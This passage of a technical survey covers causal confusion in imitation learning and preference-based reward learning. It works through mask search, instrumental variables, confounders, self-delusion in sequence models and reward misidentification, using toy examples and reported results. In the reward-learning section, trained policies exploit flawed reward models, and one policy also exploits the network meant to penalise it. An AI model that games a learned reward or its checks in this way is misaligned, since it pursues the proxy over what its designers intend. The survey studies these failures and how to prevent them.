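The method draws the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ), so promising masks come up more often. De Haan and colleagues call this an energy-based model with a linear energy. It uses n weights and a constant instead of a separate score for each of the 2ⁿ masks. After the last round, the method keeps the inputs with positive weights.

The car has two inputs, so there are four possible masks. If it starts with the light off, a car using only the camera agrees with the expert on 90% of steps. With only the light, both inputs or neither, the car never brakes and agrees on 80%. Fitting the formula to these four scores gives the camera a weight of +5 points and the light −5, so the search keeps the camera and hides the light. The true scores aren't linear, since the camera helps only when the light is hidden, but the formula still ranks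 the right mask first.

If an expert is available, the search can use the expert's answers instead of rewards. The system collects states by running policies with random masks and measures how much the masked policies disagree in each state. It asks the expert only about the states with the most disagreement, then ranks the masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers.

De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on the tasks where they had added the previous action to the inputs. With rewards, the search found the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper, and after tens of episodes it performed nearly as well as a policy without the added input. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by trial runs until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. The added input didn't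 significantly affect GAIL, presumably because GAIL evaluates a policy by the behaviour it produces. The comparison somewhat favours the mask search, since GAIL doesn't use the rewards. Designers often turn to imitation because they can't write down a reward, and in those cases only the version with an expert is available.

With expert queries, the search also found the correct masks in MountainCar and Hopper, though it closed only part of the gap in reward. The search beat DAgger when both used the same small number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But the mask search only has to choose among policies it has already trained, one of which is right by construction. DAgger doesn't need a correct policy to start from, and it can also teach a skill that the recordings lack.

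The Atari games were harder because a screen image isn't already divided into separate causes. De Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 values for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, then applied the masks to those values. Compression itself lowered the reward somewhat. Searching by reward then recovered all the reward lost to the planted number in Pong and UpNDown, and part of it in Enduro. To check the result in Pong, they replaced the hidden components with random values and redrew the image. The planted number changed while the ball and paddles stayed the same, so the search had hidden the components that encoded the number.

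Expert queries didn't work on any of the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. Missing a return in Pong loses a point, while most other disagreements with the expert don't, but a count of matching actions weights them all equally.

Both versions assume that each input is either a cause or a nuisance variable, not a blend of the two. To test this assumption, the team mixed the three MountainCar inputs with a fixed random rotation. The rotation preserved all the information, but dropping any single input would now lose part of a true cause.

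| How the search chose a mask | Reward, separate inputs | Reward, mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial episodes | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Mixing lowered the reward by 25 points with expert queries and by 8 with trial runs. Learning inputs that do separate the causes is a large subject in its own right.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies the reward-based search to ACT, a modern robot policy. Its masks act on the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the camera image, and the search keeps the mask that earns the most reward per episode. Training the features and the masked policy together may encourage the network to represent different causes in separate features, but the masking doesn't force it to. The rotated MountainCar inputs are a reason to check whether it does.

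### Choosing where demonstrations start

A developer without rewards or an expert to query may still control how each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer and colleagues use that control to decide which inputs to hide. Midway through a demonstration, almost all variables are correlated because they share a past. At the first step, only the unknown circumstances that produced the starting state can correlate them, and experimenters can remove that influence by setting the state at random.

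The method then tests each input at the first step by looking for a part of the starting state that correlates with both the input and one of the expert's actions over the next few steps. If there is none, the input cannot be passing on anything the expert responds to, so the method hides it in all further training. In the car example, the experimenters would flip a coin to decide whether to place an obstacle ahead. The obstacle changes both the camera reading and the expert's braking, so the method keeps the camera input. It hides the brake light because the obstacle does not affect the light at the first step, before anyone has braked.

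Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method is conservative, meaning that with enough demonstrations it won't hide an input that affects the expert. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same policy throughout, reacts within a known number of steps, and uses only inputs that reflect the real state of the system. The method can still keep inputs the expert doesn't use. For example, if the expert judges speed from the passing road and never looks at the speedometer, the method keeps the speedometer anyway, because it correlates with speed and speed correlates with braking. Random starts reduce the number of these unused inputs and never increase it.

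The tests used CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a dot. The images showed the previous action as a coloured square in CartPole and a moving red dot in Reacher. Trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations in CartPole and 2,000 in Reacher, the masked policy did much better than ordinary cloning in both tasks. In Reacher, it still did worse than a policy masked by hand, and Pfrommer and colleagues attribute this to imperfectly separated inputs.

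At the first step of each CartPole demonstration, there was no previous action to display, so the simulator gave the square a random colour. This made the colour independent of the starting state, which is the easiest case for the method. The method also needs a record of the true starting state, which is automatically available in a simulator but not on a real road. Finally, it needs demonstrations that start from every possible state, including those just before a crash.

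### The case that no causal graph is needed

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis and consider the search for causes unnecessary. They argue that the right remedy depends on which of three regimes of covariate shift the learner is in.

- In the *easy* regime, the learner's class of models can represent the expert. Enough data and good optimisation solve the problem.
- In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner can't represent the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner will. No state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, and the extra cost of cloning is at most TCuε.
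- In the *hard* regime, the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Only further questions to the expert can help.

They propose ALICE for the Goldilocks regime, a family of methods that needs a simulator but no more of the expert's time. The simplest version runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more or less often the learner visits each state than the expert did, and retrains the learner on the old recordings with each state weighted by that ratio. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. If the estimated ratios are accurate, the factor C disappears from the limit.

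In the car example, reweighting fails if the ratios use only what the learner sees. Steps with the light off and a "hazard" reading are 2.3 times as common when the learner drives, so they get 2.3 times the weight. But the weight applies equally to the 36 steps where the expert braked and the 76 where it didn't, so the chance of braking stays at 0.32, while the true figure on the learner's own runs is 0.69. No reweighting by visible inputs can correct this, because the relation between those inputs and the right action has changed along with the mix of inputs. If the recordings and the simulator also show whether a hazard was present, the ratios can take that into account. Hazards with the light off are five times as common when the learner drives, and weighting by that ratio recovers 0.69.

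Reweighting therefore requires every relevant variable to be recorded. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden confounders as a separate problem from causal confusion over recorded variables. In its simulated recommendation task, imitating 100 expert demonstrations gave an optimal score when the hidden context had the same distribution in use as in training. The score fell as the two distributions became more different.

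Spencer and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. They repeated cloning on standard tasks with stronger optimisation and different classes of model, and found that cloning nearly matched the expert on most of the tasks. They then added the previous action to the inputs. The table gives average rewards from 25 demonstrations for four of the tasks. The last three involve simulated robots that walk or run.

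| Task | Expert | Cloned | Cloned, with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |

The MountainCar result counts strongly against the earlier diagnosis, because the same addition had hurt de Haan and colleagues' policies on that task. The Walker2d result supports it, with a lower average and much wider variation, and the Ant results are too noisy to favor either side. The comparison also leaves out Hopper and the Atari games, which made up four of the original five tasks. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the standard tasks are too easy to show the failures that engineers meet in practice. They may well be right, but tasks that easy also left ALICE no room to improve on cloning, so the argument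 for it is still theoretical.

The choice of remedy depends only partly on this dispute. DAgger works on either account, because it collects the right action in the states that matter and doesn't require knowing why the policy went wrong there. The causal account is most useful when queries to the expert must be limited and a few of them can rule out a nuisance variable altogether.

### What the interventions cost

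Querying the expert takes up the expert's time, and the work is unpleasant. Labelling in real time means steering a vehicle that doesn't respond, since the learner is in control. De Haan and colleagues reduced the number of questions but had to assume a fairly short list of candidate causes. Their linear formula needs only n weights, but the signal used to estimate each weight can be tiny. If ten inputs all revealed the car's previous action, only one mask in 2,048 would produce a car that brakes, and the camera's weight would shrink from 5 points to about 0.01, which is too small to detect given the ordinary variation between trial runs.

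Trial runs are also dangerous. In its first 1,000 steps, the invented car meets 40 separate hazards and brakes for none of them. A supervisor could prevent the collisions by taking over the pedal whenever a hazard appears. But if the supervisor reacts at once and hands back control as soon as the road clears, the whole run has the same pattern of hazards, lights and braking as the expert's driving, so adding it to the data leaves the crucial chance at 0.32.

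The only new information is the record of *when* the supervisor stepped in. A developer could use it by giving each corrected step extra weight, but in this example the weight has to be between about 3.2 and 3.5 times that of an ordinary step. Below that range, the car still waits for the light to come on before braking. Above it, the car brakes whenever the light is on, so it never stops braking once it starts. A safer procedure can therefore be less informative, and developers who collect takeovers instead of labels should check that the data actually breaks the correlation they are targeting.

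Running a mask search in a simulator removes the danger and most of the expense, but the search can keep any nuisance variable that the simulation never varies independently of the true cause.

Recent work on robots has mostly tried to reduce the human effort that corrections require. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person steers the robot only occasionally, and the successful runs become training data for the next DAgger round. On three real-world tasks (inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball), success rose over the rounds, while the amount of steering fell or stayed about the same. A few rounds of occasional help can therefore improve a large policy, but this doesn't show that causal confusion caused the earlier failures, because corrections also teach skills that the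 policy lacked.

*BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that people correct a robot consistently along some dimensions of movement and haphazardly along others. A person guiding a plug into a socket might always fix its sideways position but vary the speed of approach. BEE trains a model to predict both the correction and its variability, then keeps the policy close to the human where corrections agree and lets reinforcement learning explore where they don't. This addresses a risk in DAgger, which treats every answer from the expert as equally meaningful and could teach a robot to copy the expert's accidental movements. The robot would still learn a consistent habit that has nothing to do with the task.

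Others want to replace the human expert. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes that two well-known refinements of DAgger, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, handle takeovers and requests for help better but still need a person to provide the corrections. It proposes having coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, build a programmed expert for each failure they observe in the robot's policy. Such an expert can answer as many queries as the learner makes, and developers can read its code to see which variables it uses. They still have to check that those variables are the right ones, because an expert that relies on a nuisance variable would pass the mistake on in every correction.

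## When the expert knew something the learner cannot observe

Searching over masks can only hide inputs that the learner already has. Kaddour and colleagues point out that human drivers react to car horns and screeching tyres, which a self-driving car with only cameras and lidar (a laser distance sensor) cannot detect. The sound affects both what the driver does and whether the drive ends well, so it is a hidden confounder, and no selection of camera and lidar readings will supply it. Similarly, the invented car never observes the hazard itself, so it disagrees with the expert on 10% of steps even with its brake light hidden.

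*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a more extreme example. Drones film a highway from above, and a learner uses the footage to imitate how drivers accelerate. The footage shows speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers were watching. In the toy version, every variable is 0 or 1. The right action is 1 when the traffic Z and the tail light L have the same value, and 0 when they differ. The expert always chooses correctly and scores 1. But for each value of Z, the recordings contain both actions equally often, so even a perfect clone chooses at random and averages 0.5. No other rule that uses only Z does better.

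### When the causal graph permits imitation

Zhang and colleagues derived a test for whether a learner can match the expert. The test starts from a causal graph containing the action X, the outcome Y and the other variables. Some of the variables may be hidden, and Y usually is.

1. Delete every arrow that leaves X. Any association that remains between X and Y is then not due to the action's effect.
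2. Look for a set of inputs, all available to the learner, that blocks every remaining path between X and Y.
3. If such a set exists, a policy cloned from exactly those inputs reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes. If none exists, the graph and recordings of this kind cannot guarantee a match.

Using a variable as an input usually blocks the paths that run through it. But if two arrows on a path both point into the variable, that path carries no association until the learner uses the variable as an input.

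The highway example fails the test because the learner never sees the tail light, L, and so cannot block the path X ← L → Y. The light influences the driver and also determines which action is right. If the arrow from L to Y were removed, the example would pass. Drivers would still react to the light, but it would not affect how well the drive goes. A clone that uses only Z would then accelerate at different moments from the expert but do equally well overall.

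A third version of the highway example shows that an extra input can make imitation worse. The recordings now include the braking of a car in the left lane, which depends on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. Z alone passes the test, but Z together with the left car's braking fails, because using the braking opens a path from the tail light to the weather. Zhang and colleagues tested both policies on a partly synthetic version of real highway data. The distance between the policy's outcomes and the expert's, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.0018 with Z alone and 0.2937 with both inputs.

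The invented car fails the test because the hazard both makes the expert brake and determines whether braking was right. The camera reading is an effect of the hazard and isn't on the path between the expert's braking and whether it was right, so using the reading doesn't block that path. A car with a 99% accurate camera would also fail, even though it would drive almost as well as the expert, because the test checks only whether an exact match is guaranteed, not how close a learner can get.

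When a causal graph fails the test for whether imitation is possible, the recorded data sometimes still make it possible. If the data include a variable through which the action has all its influence on the outcome, and reveal how a policy would affect that variable, the learner can look for a policy that gives it the same distribution as the expert did. In an experiment that used images of handwritten digits as one of the variables, this method came within 0.0634 of the expert's outcomes, against 0.1900 for cloning. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the graphical test to learners that take several actions in a row. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) covers graphs in which some dependences disappear in certain circumstances. The original test is quick to compute, as the 2023 paper notes, but obtaining the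 graph is hard.

### Cancelling noise that lasts

A hidden variable can also disturb the expert's actions without giving the expert any information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. A lasting gust pushes the quadcopter to the left and keeps turning it left once it is there. The recordings therefore link being on the left with turning further left, and a clone may learn to turn left there even though the pilot was steering right.

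Their remedy comes from econometrics. An *instrument* is a variable that shifts the input for reasons unrelated to the confounder. Swamy and colleagues use an earlier state of the craft, which must meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the noise in the current action.
- It affects the current action only through the current state.
- It does affect the current state.

An invented pilot shows how the method works. Let s be the craft's distance from the line in metres. At each step the pilot steers back by half that distance, and each random gust u, with a variance of 1, affects two successive actions:

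a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}

s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t

The gust u_{t−1} is part of the current action and, through the previous action, also helped determine the current position. Cloning fits the recorded actions to the recorded positions, so it gives a correction of only 0.25 per metre, half the true value. In the same wind, a clone that steers this weakly strays about 1.4 times as far from the line as the pilot did.

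Instrumental regression has two stages.

1. Predict the current position from the previous one. Here the best prediction is 0.75 s_{t−1}. It contains no trace of the gust u_{t−1}, which had not yet moved the craft.
2. Fit the recorded actions to the *predicted* positions. The slope is −0.5, the pilot's true correction.

Swamy and colleagues built two versions of the method for nonlinear policies. DoubIL clones a policy, uses it in a simulator to generate a fresh next state from each recorded state, and then trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded next action from the simulated state. ResiduIL, which needs no simulator, trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from the previous state, and trains the policy until those errors are unpredictable. Both came closer than cloning to the expert's intended actions in three simulated control tasks, and in two of them they nearly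 matched the expert's performance with enough data. The experimenters added the noise themselves and knew how long it lasted, so the instrument was valid by construction.

The method also assumes that the noise adds to the intended action. This assumption lets it succeed on graphs that fail the test of Zhang and colleagues. Without it, the data give only upper and lower limits on the expert's response. If gusts last longer, the instrument must come from further back in time, where it is more weakly related to the current state. For the invented pilot, the covariance between an earlier position and the current one halves with each further step back. The method would not help the car with the brake light, because the hidden hazard is the expert's reason for braking and removing its influence would leave nothing to imitate.

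### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A learner with memory might infer the hidden variable from what happens during the task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can go wrong in sequence models, which predict each item in a record from everything before it. In recordings of an expert, each action is evidence of what the expert knew. Once the model acts for itself, the record also includes its own actions, which don't provide that evidence because the model chose them without the expert's knowledge.

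Their example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. Their expert always picks correctly, but suppose this one picks the prize box 90% of the time. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o whatever the model observes afterwards. There are two ways to update the probability of θ:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

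The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first formula is right when watching the expert. The second is right when the model made the choice, and it omits P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have made the same choice.

Suppose the model picks box 1 at random and has not yet seen anything. The probability that the prize is there should stay at 50%. The first formula instead gives

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

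Opening the box would correct the mistake. But the mistake can persist if the boxes stay shut and the only feedback is a sign that reads "prize" or "frog" and is right 75% of the time. The table follows a model that picks box 1 twice and gets "frog" both times.

| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | With the action term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 50% | 50% |
| After choosing box 1 | 90% | 50% |
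| After the first "frog" | 75% | 25% |
| After choosing box 1 again | 96% | 25% |
| After the second "frog" | 90% | 10% |

Each choice multiplies the odds on box 1 by nine, and each "frog" divides them by only three. The model can therefore stay with its first choice however often the sign contradicts it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They simulated a game with five levers, in which the expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time, and ran each formula three times, for 20 rounds each time. With the action term, the model pulled the same wrong lever 19 times in one run, mostly pulled a different wrong lever in another, and settled on the best lever in the third. Without the action term, it mostly pulled the best lever by the end of all three runs.

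The car that never brakes has the same fault. It treats its unlit brake light as evidence that there was no hazard, when the light is off only because the car did not brake. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem in language models too, where the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. A model may build on its own false statement as if an informed writer had made it. They illustrate this with an imagined conversation but did not measure it. They say the effect should be small when the observations reveal most of what was hidden.

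### Training that corrects the delusion

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model chooses an action and continues from its consequences, while an expert who knows θ reveals what the right action would have been. The loss is −log P(expert's action), so the model learns to predict the expert's choice from a history that contains the model's own actions. They call this counterfactual teaching because nobody carries out the expert's action. The model also trains on the observations that actually occurred, which they call factual teaching.

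In the two-box game without the sign, an expert who has picked box 1 picks it again 82% of the time, and a clone learns this probability. When the model picks box 1 at random, the expert's answer is box 1 only 50% of the time, so the model learns that its own pick gives no information about the prize.

The expert has to be available during training, because recordings cannot supply these answers. If the recorded expert picked box 1 and the model picks box 2, the rest of the recording only shows what happened after box 1 was picked. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, since that expert probably picked box 2 because the prize was in it. The problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. DAgger collects the same kind of answer, although its designers were concerned with unfamiliar states.

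Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, compared on-policy training, which uses situations that the learner's own actions produce, with off-policy training, which uses only situations that the expert's actions produce. They first applied the two formulas directly to the five-lever game, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. After 2,000 steps, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a slight change in either error rate could change the outcome. Where it failed, it kept pulling its first lever and was right one time in five. It did better when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's actions were then weaker evidence for the learner to misuse.

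They then trained networks to control two simulated running robots whose target speed was at first known only to the expert. Giving a clone the last five steps as memory made it perform worse. DAgger did not perform worse with the same memory, and eventually predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without memory. Each result comes from only four runs, but the pattern matches the formulas' predictions.

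The accompanying theorem also explains how memory can help despite the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues. If the hidden variable stays fixed, and the learner can observe enough of its effects to infer it and can recover from early mistakes, an on-policy learner's average performance approaches the expert's as the episode grows longer. When a tail light matters only for a moment, the learner has no time to infer its state. The average also gives almost no weight to mistakes made at the start, even though one of them could be fatal on a real road.

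### Inferring the hidden variable without asking the expert

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, replace the expert's answers with exploration.

1. The learner acts in the environment without knowing θ, and an inference network learns to estimate θ from how the environment responds.
2. The network estimates θ for each stored expert recording.
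3. Cloning fits a policy to the recordings, with the estimate as an extra input.
4. In use, the policy updates the estimate after each response and acts on the latest one.

Since the exploring learner doesn't know θ, its actions carry no information about θ. The network can therefore learn only from the responses, which gives the formula without the action term.

The team tested the method on a lunar lander whose side-engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and another with a hidden destination. It clearly outperformed a clone with memory. It matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third. In that task the robot often set off in the wrong direction, and the expert's extra answers helped DAgger recover. GAIL, which also needs access to the environment but no further answers from the expert, did worse than cloning on both robot tasks. In theory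 such methods can cope with hidden confounders, so the difficulty seems to lie in training them.

These results came from an unlimited supply of new expert recordings and a θ that never changed within an episode, whereas hazards on a road come and go. The method also can't recover a hidden variable that influences the expert but doesn't affect anything the learner observes. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone could in principle be enough, but the proof assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length, each visiting every state-action pair infinitely often.

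### Hidden knowledge and noise together

Real recordings may contain both things the expert knew and noise the expert didn't intend. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis, treats the two together. In Shao's example, airline staff set profit margins with holidays and events in mind that the data omit, and then fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff, shift the final price. The recorded action is

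a_t = π_E(s_t, v_t) + e_t

where π_E is the expert's policy, v_t is what only the expert knew and e_t is the noise. The history up to the present, h_t, offers clues about v_t. If noise from k steps ago is independent of noise now, the history that ended k steps ago can serve as the instrument. The policy π must then satisfy

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

so that its errors average zero whatever the older history was. Shao's algorithm, DML-IL, learns to generate recent histories from older ones and fits the policy to the generated versions. Without hidden knowledge, the framework reduces to the noisy pilot's problem. Without noise, it covers the hidden contexts of Swamy and colleagues and of Vuorio and colleagues. In a simulated ticket market, methods that didn't distinguish the two failed to imitate the expert.

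The framework handles noise more convincingly than self-delusion. Its target policy averages over what the expert might have known given the recorded history, which includes the expert's own actions. In the two-box game, that average uses the formula with the action term, so a model that picked box 1 at random would again put 90% on box 1. Shao classes the hidden variable of Ortega and colleagues as noise, but in their example the expert knows that variable.

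### What recordings cannot confirm

Every method here needs a causal graph, a valid instrument or further interaction, and recordings cannot establish that a graph is correct or an instrument valid. In the highway example, whether imitation can succeed depends on whether the tail light directly affects the outcome. The drone footage shows neither the tail light nor the outcome, so more footage cannot settle the question. The 2022 argument about scale relied on the same limitation.

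Instruments are only slightly easier to check. If the invented pilot's gusts affected three successive actions instead of two, the previous position would no longer be a valid instrument, and the two-stage method would give a correction of 0.34 per metre instead of 0.5. Using the position two steps back would still give 0.5. Comparing the two estimates would reveal a problem but not which instrument was wrong, and instruments that share a flaw can agree on a false answer. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, give a formal test for finding a valid instrument when a confounder affects actions over several steps. The test relies on their assumed causal model, which the user still has to justify. Shao considers it generally intractable to verify an instrument from a fixed dataset and asks the user for an upper limit on how long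 the noise lasts. Too high a limit weakens the instrument, and too low a limit makes it invalid.

Interaction avoids these assumptions but exposes the learner to conditions it doesn't yet understand. Vuorio and colleagues introduce their method with the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A car without the forecast would have to learn about the ice by skidding.

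## Choosing training situations and comparisons that separate the true goal from its proxies

Behavioural cloning requires an expert to copy, while training a policy on a reward model's scores requires only people who can judge results. But any confusion in the reward model does more damage, because a cloned policy drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas training on a reward model pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour unlike anything that people compared.

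A common way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each step of a run a reward, and the run's score R is the sum. The chance that a person prefers run B to run A is then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A run's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between its score and its rival's. Two runs with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a run that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

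### Accurate reward models with the wrong goal

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tested this procedure on three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The preferences came from each task's built-in reward function, so they were perfectly consistent. The team generated 324 runs of varying quality and compared every pair, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

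| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one, so weak policy training doesn't explain the failures. In Feeding, it gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

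The trained feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and on behind it. Let s be the distance from the patient's mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward, leaving out its other terms, is −|s|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like −s. The two formulas agree in front of the face, so a spoon 10 cm in front scores −10 on both. At 10 cm behind the head, the true reward is still −10 but the learned one is +10. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, so the comparisons did little to distinguish the two formulas.

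Reacher failed because of distractor features, inputs that the true reward ignores. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the recorded runs, and the trained arm folded up and spun at speeds the recordings never contained. Removing the distractors greatly improved Reacher, and adding them back lowered performance almost linearly. Removing distractors did not help Feeding, where the misused input is a real cause of the reward. Searching for inputs to hide, as de Haan and colleagues did for cloned policies, would fail there too.

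In *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, Kirk and Krueger (2022) responded to an earlier version of the paper. They doubted that such results show much about preference learning in general, since in their view any model that learns a hard task from limited, fixed data without pretraining is likely to generalise badly.

The published results partly support this objection. In Feeding, success rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. The 52,326 comparisons also involve only 324 runs, so they cover less varied behavior than their number suggests. But the same increase in data raised success only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher and from 0.000 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching, and larger reward models did not reliably lead to better policies. Tien and colleagues did not try a pretrained reward model, so that part of the objection remains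 open.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the recorded runs, using a second network to estimate how far it had strayed. The policy did even worse, apparently because it learned to exploit the second network as well. They also tried collecting fresh comparisons, much as DAgger asks an expert about the states a learner reaches. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and trained further. The policy still behaved poorly, even though test error stayed very low. The paper does not establish why, but it shows that comparing the policy's latest runs does not always solve the problem. The feeding robot's developers need comparisons that distinguish −|s| from −s, and a reward model that changes in response to them.

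### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study the problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a reward model could learn to reward standing still anywhere. The other three tasks change between training and testing. In one, the agent must pick up a key, and the keys are mostly yellow in training but can be any colour in testing.

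Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), spends part of a fixed budget of questions on random comparisons and the rest on comparisons it selects.

1. Train a reward model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Drawing several sets of weights then gives several slightly different reward models.
2. Use each of these models to predict where an unsorted run would rank among the runs already sorted. Choose the run whose rank would reveal most about which models are right.
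3. Ask a person to compare that run with a few sorted runs until its place is clear. The current reward model suggests where to start.
4. Record that the run beats everything below it and loses to everything above it. Add all these comparisons to the data, train again, and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, one based on reaching the goal and the other on still water. A person compares a run that crosses the goal without stopping with a run that stands still in the wrong place. If the person has a 90% chance of preferring the goal run under the first model and a 10% chance under the second, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information on average. If the chance were the same under both models, the answer would provide no information, because neither choice would favour either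 model. This is true even at 50%, where the person's choice is hardest to predict.

The table compares IMPEC with ordinary preference learning from random comparisons. Each method had 300 questions in four of the tasks and 600 in Lava-Position and Go to Door. The returns are averages over five runs, with standard deviations, and the p-value is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

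| Task | Return, random comparisons | Return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

IMPEC's average is higher everywhere, but only the Lava-Position result is statistically convincing. The large deviations for random comparisons come from runs in which the reward model learned the wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with random comparisons. Choosing informative pairs without building the sorted list also led to 6 failures, which suggests that the extra comparisons from sorting are needed too, though these counts are small. IMPEC's clearest practical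 benefit is that it needs less data, since random comparisons needed about ten times as much to become equally consistent.

IMPEC can only use comparisons between runs that have already been recorded. If the agent never stands still away from the goal in those runs, no available comparison distinguishes still water from reaching the goal. Language model developers can sometimes create the missing comparison by editing one attribute of a response.

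### Training predictors to disagree

IMPEC also depends on its sampled reward models having different ideas of the goal. Networks trained separately on the same data often settle on the same simple feature, in which case they agree with one another and no question looks worth asking. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, force the differences to appear. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, on two sets of data. One set has labels. The other has none, and comes from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

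- each head's error on the labelled data
- the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when one head's answers give no clue to another's
- a penalty on heads whose mix of answers on the unlabelled data is far from the expected mix, which stops a head from giving every example the same label

Rewarding plain disagreement would not work, because a head could reverse all of another head's answers while using the same feature. Once the heads have diverged, people label a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of those examples right.

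The main test used photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled photographs included some birds against the opposite background. Classifiers were scored on worst-group accuracy, which is their accuracy on the combination of bird and background they classify worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised that only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify by the bird. When background and label were perfectly correlated in training, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

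DivDis was weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where it scored 55.0%. A competing method scored 81.1% when its developers could use labels for the misleading attribute to tune it, but 40.6% without those labels. Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether heads trained this way would find the rival goals in a set of human preferences.

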